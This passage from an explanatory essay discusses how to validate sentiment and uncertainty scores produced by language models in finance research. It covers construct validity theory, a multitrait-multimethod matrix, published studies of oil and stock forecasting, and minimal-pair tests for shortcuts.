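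They called this web of expected relationships a nomological network. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates the Greek word behind the term as "lawful". For uncertainty about oil, a researcher might expect scores to rise when professional forecasts diverge and when option prices imply large price swings, and to fall once producers have met and settled output. The researcher should write these expectations down before seeing the data, because almost any correlation is easy to explain afterwards.

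The network combines three kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that the scores agree with other measures of the same construct, such as human ratings of uncertainty. Discriminant evidence shows that they differ from measures of other constructs, such as polarity. Criterion evidence shows that they are related to an outside outcome, such as later price swings.

A criterion can be as flawed as the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than a test score. They also point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, and later trusted the thermometer over touch. Researchers could likewise come to trust LLM scores over human coding. But people came to trust thermometers because they gave regular results, such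 as steady melting points, and physicists eventually explained why they worked.

In 1995, the psychologist Samuel Messick described six aspects of construct validity: a test's content, the process that produces the answers, the structure of the scores, how widely the results generalize, their relationship with other measures, and the consequences of using them. He also distinguished between tests that leave out part of the construct and tests that include something irrelevant to it. An uncertainty score has the first problem if it responds only to hedge words, and the second if it rises with grim wording.

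In 2004, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a simpler rival view, that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone can't establish this. Readings from a bathroom scale correlate with height, because taller people tend to weigh more, but the scale doesn't measure height.

With texts, a researcher can test causes directly by adding doubt to an article and checking whether its uncertainty score rises. Defenders of the network approach can reply that correlations are the best evidence researchers have because they usually can't observe the causes, but that limit doesn't apply to the uncertainty an article expresses. Uncertainty in the oil market itself affects the score only through what journalists choose to write, so a researcher who wants to measure it must also defend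 the link between the market and the coverage.

### Polarity, intensity and uncertainty from two models

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a table of correlations between several properties, each measured by several methods, to examine convergent and discriminant evidence together. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* describes the table as partly an attempt to give researchers the practical procedure that the nomological network lacked.

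In the invented table below, models A and B scored the same articles for polarity, intensity and uncertainty. The diagonal contains reliabilities, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* recommends, measured here as correlations between two runs of the same model. Bold figures are correlations between the two models' scores for the same property.

| | A: polarity | A: intensity | A: uncertainty | B: polarity | B: intensity | B: uncertainty |
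|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polarity | 0.97 | | | | | |
| A: intensity | 0.20 | 0.93 | | | | |
| A: uncertainty | -0.60 | -0.25 | 0.94 | | | |
| B: polarity | **0.70** | 0.12 | -0.42 | 0.95 | | |
| B: intensity | 0.10 | **0.50** | -0.12 | 0.15 | 0.90 | |
| B: uncertainty | -0.39 | -0.10 | **0.30** | -0.55 | -0.20 | 0.91 |

Each bold figure should be substantial and, ignoring the sign, larger than the correlations between different properties in the same rows and columns. Polarity and intensity pass. Uncertainty fails because the two models' uncertainty scores correlate at only 0.30, while model A's uncertainty scores correlate at -0.60 with its own polarity scores and at -0.42 with model B's polarity scores.

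Tone could also explain most of the 0.30 correlation between the two models' uncertainty scores. If each model's uncertainty score were its polarity score reversed, plus unrelated noise, the two uncertainty scores would still correlate at 0.23 (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.55). That would leave little agreement specific to uncertainty. Repeating the runs would not reveal this problem, since both models reproduce their own uncertainty scores almost perfectly.

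However, bad news may really be more uncertain than good news. Adding human coders as a third method would help to show this, because if it is true, their polarity and uncertainty ratings should be related too. Human ratings would also make the test harder to pass by accident. Campbell and Fiske wanted confirmation from independent methods, and two language models that receive the same prompt are not very independent.

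Dai and colleagues collected the scores needed for a table like this but published only part of it. GPT-4o's and Llama's weekly scores correlated most strongly on polarity, at 0.53, so the two models agreed less about uncertainty. Dai and colleagues don't report how strongly each model's uncertainty scores were related to its polarity scores.

### Several scores in one call

A model's scores can be strongly linked partly because it produces them in a single reply. The oil-news prompt requested polarity before uncertainty, so the polarity score is already part of the input when the model generates the uncertainty score. For example, a model asked only about uncertainty might give an article a score of 0.7 with probability 0.2. After writing a polarity of -0.8, it might give the same article that uncertainty score with probability 0.4. This resembles the halo effect in human raters, where a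 general impression affects their ratings of separate qualities.

The researcher can test whether scoring the properties together affects their correlation by having the model score each one in a separate call for perhaps 300 articles, with the definitions and settings unchanged. If the correlation between model A's polarity and uncertainty scores weakens from -0.60 to about -0.40, the single call probably caused much of it. If it stays at -0.60, the model may treat bad news as uncertain even when it scores uncertainty alone, or the two properties may really occur together. Reversing the order of the fields needs fewer calls, only one per article, but each score can still influence the ones after it.

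A rule in the prompt can also make scores for different constructs depend on each other. In *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*, Kilian and Kleffmann (2026) collected about 620,000 Reddit posts and comments about GameStop, AMC and Nokia shares. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored each batch of 50 entries for sentiment, bullishness, sarcasm and relevance in a single call. Sentiment and bullishness are worth separating, because someone can be furious with investors betting against GameStop and still intend to hold the shares. But the prompt told the model to give neutral posts a zero on all four scales. A post announcing the date of GameStop's next earnings report is neutral and clearly relevant, yet under this rule its relevance is 0. Scoring each construct in a separate call would not fix this unless the researchers also removed the rule.

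### A closer match with readers and a weaker link to share prices

Convergent and criterion evidence can favor different measures. In the study of economic policy uncertainty that Hartley first posted in November 2025, the measure that best matched human readers no longer showed a well-known relationship with share prices.

Hartley took the articles that students had judged for Baker and colleagues and removed duplicates and unreadable items, leaving 10,393. Hartley fine-tuned models on 70% of these and kept 10% for the final test. The original keyword rule found 45% of the articles that the students had put in the category, while the best model found 82%.

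A model called Longformer also made more errors on articles the students were unsure about, misclassifying 37% of them compared with 18% of those they were certain about. The keyword rule was wrong about 40% of the time in both groups. Hartley then trained models on articles up to 2005 and built monthly indices for 2006 to 2012. The keyword rule's index had a correlation of 0.24 with an index based on the students' labels. Longformer's had a correlation of 0.70, or 0.78 when Hartley added up the model's probabilities instead of applying a cutoff.

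This is strong convergent evidence, but the model was trained on the same kind of labels it was tested against, so it may have learned the students' labeling habits as well as their understanding of sentiment.

From 1900 to 1950, a 10% rise in the published keyword index went with share returns about 0.3 percentage points lower in the same month. For the model-based indices, the relationship was close to zero. A researcher who judged validity by the link to share prices would therefore have chosen the keyword index, even though it matched readers less well.

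To explain the difference, Hartley used FinBERT to classify the tone of the articles that Longformer had flagged. Depending on the cutoff, 82% to 84% were neutral, 13% to 15% negative and about 3% positive. An index built only from the negative articles restored nearly all the relationship with returns at the two lower cutoffs, but not at the strictest. Hartley infers that the keyword rule tends to select alarmed coverage, while the model also picks up routine reports on policy.

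The inference is plausible, but Hartley gives no breakdown of tone for the articles that the keyword rule flags. The published keyword index also came from different newspapers, and its historical version included extra terms such as "war" and "tariff". FinBERT may misclassify the tone of newspapers from 1910 because it was built for modern financial text. A more direct test would apply both methods to the same collection and have people rate the tone of the articles each method flags.

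### What the oil forecasts show

Researchers often defend a sentiment score by pointing out that it predicts something, such as oil prices. Successful prediction shows that the score contains real information, because random numbers couldn't forecast prices, but that information need not be sentiment.

The table gives the main results from Dai and colleagues, averaged over five test periods.

| Source of the features | Number of features | AUC | Weeks predicted correctly |
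|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Vantage, the news vendor | 4 | 0.569 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.634 | 54% |
| GPT-4o and FinBERT | 16 | 0.652 | 56% |

Oil rose in about 53% of weeks, so always predicting a rise would have been right about as often as the forecasts based on GPT-4o. The AUC is more favorable because it also reflects how well the forecasts rank the weeks by likelihood of a rise. But in the comparison with the vendor, GPT-4o has almost three times as many features, some with no equivalent in the vendor's data, so the gap could come from better polarity scores, the extra dimensions or both. Dai and colleagues also tuned the forecasting method by cross-validation. If the published results come from the same five periods, they are all probably somewhat too high.

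None of these AUCs applies to uncertainty alone. Measuring its contribution would require removing the uncertainty features and seeing how far the AUC falls. Dai and colleagues instead calculated how much each feature influenced the predictions of their best forecasting model. GPT-4o's average intensity ranked first, the spread of FinBERT's polarity second, and the weekly change in GPT-4o's uncertainty score third. This shows that the forecasting model used the "uncertainty" score, but it would have used the score in the same way if GPT-4o had actually been scoring grim tone or a type of article that was common during the pandemic.

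The directions of the effects don't show whether the scores measure the intended construct either. High uncertainty pushed the forecasts towards a fall in the price, while rising uncertainty pushed them towards a rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that the level and the change may convey different information. That is possible, but no theory stated in advance predicted this pattern, and the opposite pattern would have been as easy to explain.

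A more natural prediction is that uncertainty precedes large price moves in either direction. Dai and colleagues could use their existing data to check whether weeks with high uncertainty scores precede larger absolute returns. The test should control for polarity and recent price swings, because bad news and turbulent markets often occur together. A clear positive association would be better evidence that the score measures uncertainty than a higher AUC for predicting price direction.

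### Twelve models, expert labels and market reactions

Agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that sentiment scores are linked to markets. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, tested twelve sentiment models on 2,264 sentences from Financial PhraseBank that human annotators had labeled unanimously. Three dictionary methods got 54% to 64% right, four open LLMs 73% to 92%, and five models specialized in finance 92% to nearly 100%. The two most accurate models had been fine-tuned on the same collection of sentences, so their results are weak evidence of accuracy on new text.

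They then applied the models to 221 quarterly earnings announcements by 15 large American companies. Several models' scores were significantly related to the earnings surprise, the gap between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts. None was significantly related to the next day's share return. Claude Opus 4.5, which they tested separately, got 94% of the sentences right, but its scores were not significantly related to next-day returns either.

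Bisharat and Hean conclude that accuracy on labeled sentences differs from economic usefulness. Their results are consistent with that, but their market test was weak. With 221 announcements, a correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a small real effect. They also measured returns from the close of trading on the announcement day to the next day's close. JPMorgan Chase and several other companies in the sample usually publish their results before trading opens, so much of the market's reaction to their results came before the measurement began.

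Even a perfect measure of tone might fail this test. Share prices respond to the difference between news and expectations, and an announcement can have a positive tone even when profits are lower than investors expected. The earnings surprise accounts for expectations, but companies write their own announcements and may describe a poor quarter in positive terms. The models did best on the largest surprises, good or bad, where a company has less freedom to choose its tone.

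### The forecaster's reply

If a column of numbers reliably improves oil forecasts on new data, a trader can use it whether or not it measures sentiment. Cronbach and Meehl accept this for prediction. They note that an employer who uses a test with wooden blocks doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, as long as the scores predict something useful.

The reply is sound as long as the forecaster makes no claim about what the numbers mean and conditions stay similar. But Dai and colleagues make such a claim when they conclude that uncertainty and intensity carry predictive information beyond polarity. When conditions change, forecasters also need some idea of what a score measures. If "uncertainty" worked from 2020 to 2025 because it identified pandemic news, it will stop working when that news disappears, whereas a measure of doubt about supply is more likely to stay useful.

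The study of Reddit posts shows that a predictive link found for one company may not hold for others. Kilian and Kleffmann combined their scores with each post's popularity into an index that was supposed to rise with bullishness. Yet for AMC, a higher index was followed by significantly lower returns the next day. For GameStop and Nokia, they found no significant relationship. They did not adjust for the number of tests, so the AMC result may be partly luck. Either way, it gives no reason to expect the index to predict returns for a fourth company.

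### Correct codes from mere correlates

Pita argued in June 2026 that a model may assign correct codes without measuring the construct. It can reach the right code through a surface feature that usually accompanies the construct, such as harsh wording in articles about uncertain supply. Agreement with human coders stays high as long as the feature and the construct occur together. If they stop occurring together, perhaps because a newspaper with a calmer style is added to the collection, the model will assign wrong codes, and the earlier agreement scores won't reveal the errors.

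Pita finds signs of such a shortcut in a study by Hou and colleagues, who had GPT models code students' comments on course readings. One category required an original argument, which a coder can recognise only by comparing the comment with the reading. The prompt instead had the model look for words such as "think" and "believe". When the researchers also supplied the reading, accuracy fell. Pita takes this as evidence that the model relied on surface features, since the reading should help a coder who is judging originality. The evidence isn't conclusive, because longer input can also distract a model. The oil-news prompt could lead to a similar shortcut, since it lists hedge words as signs of uncertainty.

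In the proposed remedy, called grain calibration, the researcher splits the construct into the components its theory requires and turns each into a yes-or-no question. The model must quote the passage that supports each answer. A stated rule then combines the answers into a code. This invented example shows possible questions and evidence for uncertainty about oil supply.

| Question | Passage the model quotes |
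|---|---|
| Does the article describe a supply decision or event whose outcome is still open? | "Ministers meet on Sunday to consider a cut" |
| Does anyone express doubt or disagreement about the outcome? | "Delegates are split" |
| Does that doubt concern the amount of oil supplied? | "over how many barrels to remove" |

Pita would estimate the weight of each question by fitting the rule to human codes, using a linear rule for constructs that vary by degree. The researcher compares the weights with the theory. If the second question receives all the weight and the third receives none, the score measures doubt about any subject, including lawsuits and elections. The researcher would then rewrite the questions or the rule and try again.

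Pita leaves demonstrating the method to a forthcoming paper. The model may reach an answer first and then find a passage to support it. It may also use a shortcut for each small question, and weights fitted to human codes can reproduce the coders' mistakes. Pita acknowledges that a process open to inspection can still be the wrong one. The quotations are still useful, because a reader can see at once when a passage doesn't support the answer. The researcher can also delete the quoted passage and ask again. If the answer stays the same and nothing else in the article supports it, the model probably didn't rely on that passage.

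### The same objection to human coders

Human raters use shortcuts too. In the speed-dating study, human judges and ChatGPT both took negative phrasing as a sign of rejection. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* reports a larger test, in which 571 people without expert training labeled short texts, including sentences from earnings calls that they rated for empathy. Those who rated themselves higher on emotional intelligence agreed less often with trained annotators. The odds of a match fell by about a third with each extra point on the seven-point scale.

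The participants had highlighted the words that influenced them. Those with higher emotional intelligence seemed to mistake apologies, thanks and expressions of concern for empathy, while the trained annotators looked for signs that the speaker had considered another person's perspective. The trained annotators may have used too narrow a definition, but either way, the same "empathetic" label could rest on quite different evidence.

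Psychologists have not always met their own standards either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown because few researchers have tested it the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

Pita's objection therefore applies to human coding as well, and failing to meet it doesn't make a model worse than a person. Coders can explain their decisions in an interview, though people also invent reasons afterwards. A more practical difference is that a shortcut used by a single model can affect all the texts, while one coder's private shortcut affects only a tenth of them if ten coders share the work equally.

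### Changing one feature at a time

Minimal pairs test for shortcuts directly. A minimal pair is two versions of a text that differ in one feature, so any consistent difference between their scores must come from that feature. McCoy and colleagues used a related idea when they wrote test sentences in which a model's usual shortcut would give the wrong answer.

For an uncertainty score, the changes could include the following.

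- Hedging: "Output will fall in June" becomes "Output may fall in June". Uncertainty should rise.
- Doubt without hedge words: "Output will fall in June" becomes "Nobody knows whether output will fall in June". Uncertainty should rise by at least as much.
- A hedge word without doubt: "The terminal stores two million barrels" becomes "The terminal could store two million barrels even in 1990". The second version describes a known capacity, so uncertainty should stay the same.
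- Tone: "Producers cut output by 5%" becomes "Producers savagely slash output by 5%". Uncertainty should stay the same.
- Length: the second version has an extra paragraph of settled background facts. Uncertainty should stay the same.
- Company name: one large oil company replaces another of similar size. Uncertainty should stay the same.

How a score should change depends on the codebook. Harsher wording should lower polarity if polarity means tone, but should leave it unchanged if polarity means the expected effect on the oil price. Under the price definition, hedging can move polarity towards zero, because a possible cut should affect the price less than a certain one. Replacing Saudi Aramco with a small driller changes how much oil is at stake, and with a different name the score may also reflect training data about what later happened to that company.

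The researcher should make each change in about 100 articles from the study's own collection and have two people confirm that nothing else important changed. The model then scores both versions in separate calls. It should also score the originals twice, to separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation between runs. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average difference across 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.03.

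Suppose the test gives these invented results.

| Change | Expected effect on uncertainty | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge word added | Rise | +0.22 |
| Doubt expressed without a hedge word | Rise | +0.05 |
| Hedge word added without doubt | None | +0.15 |
| Harsher tone | None | +0.18 |
| Extra background | None | +0.01 |
| Similar company named | None | 0.00 |

This score doesn't depend on length or company names, but it mostly measures hedge words and harsh tone. It barely changes when an article expresses doubt in other ways. The score might still have correlated fairly well with human ratings, because articles about uncertain events often contain hedge words and harsh language.

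The harm from sensitivity to tone depends on how often tone varies in the collection. If 40% of articles contain hedging that adds 0.22, hedging contributes a variance of 0.22² × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.012. If half the articles use harsh wording that adds 0.18, tone contributes 0.18² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.008, about two thirds as much. If only 5% use it, tone contributes 0.0015. A six-year average could hide the problem, because harsh wording may be rare in quiet months and common in a crisis. The uncertainty index would then rise in every crisis, even when nobody doubted the outcome.
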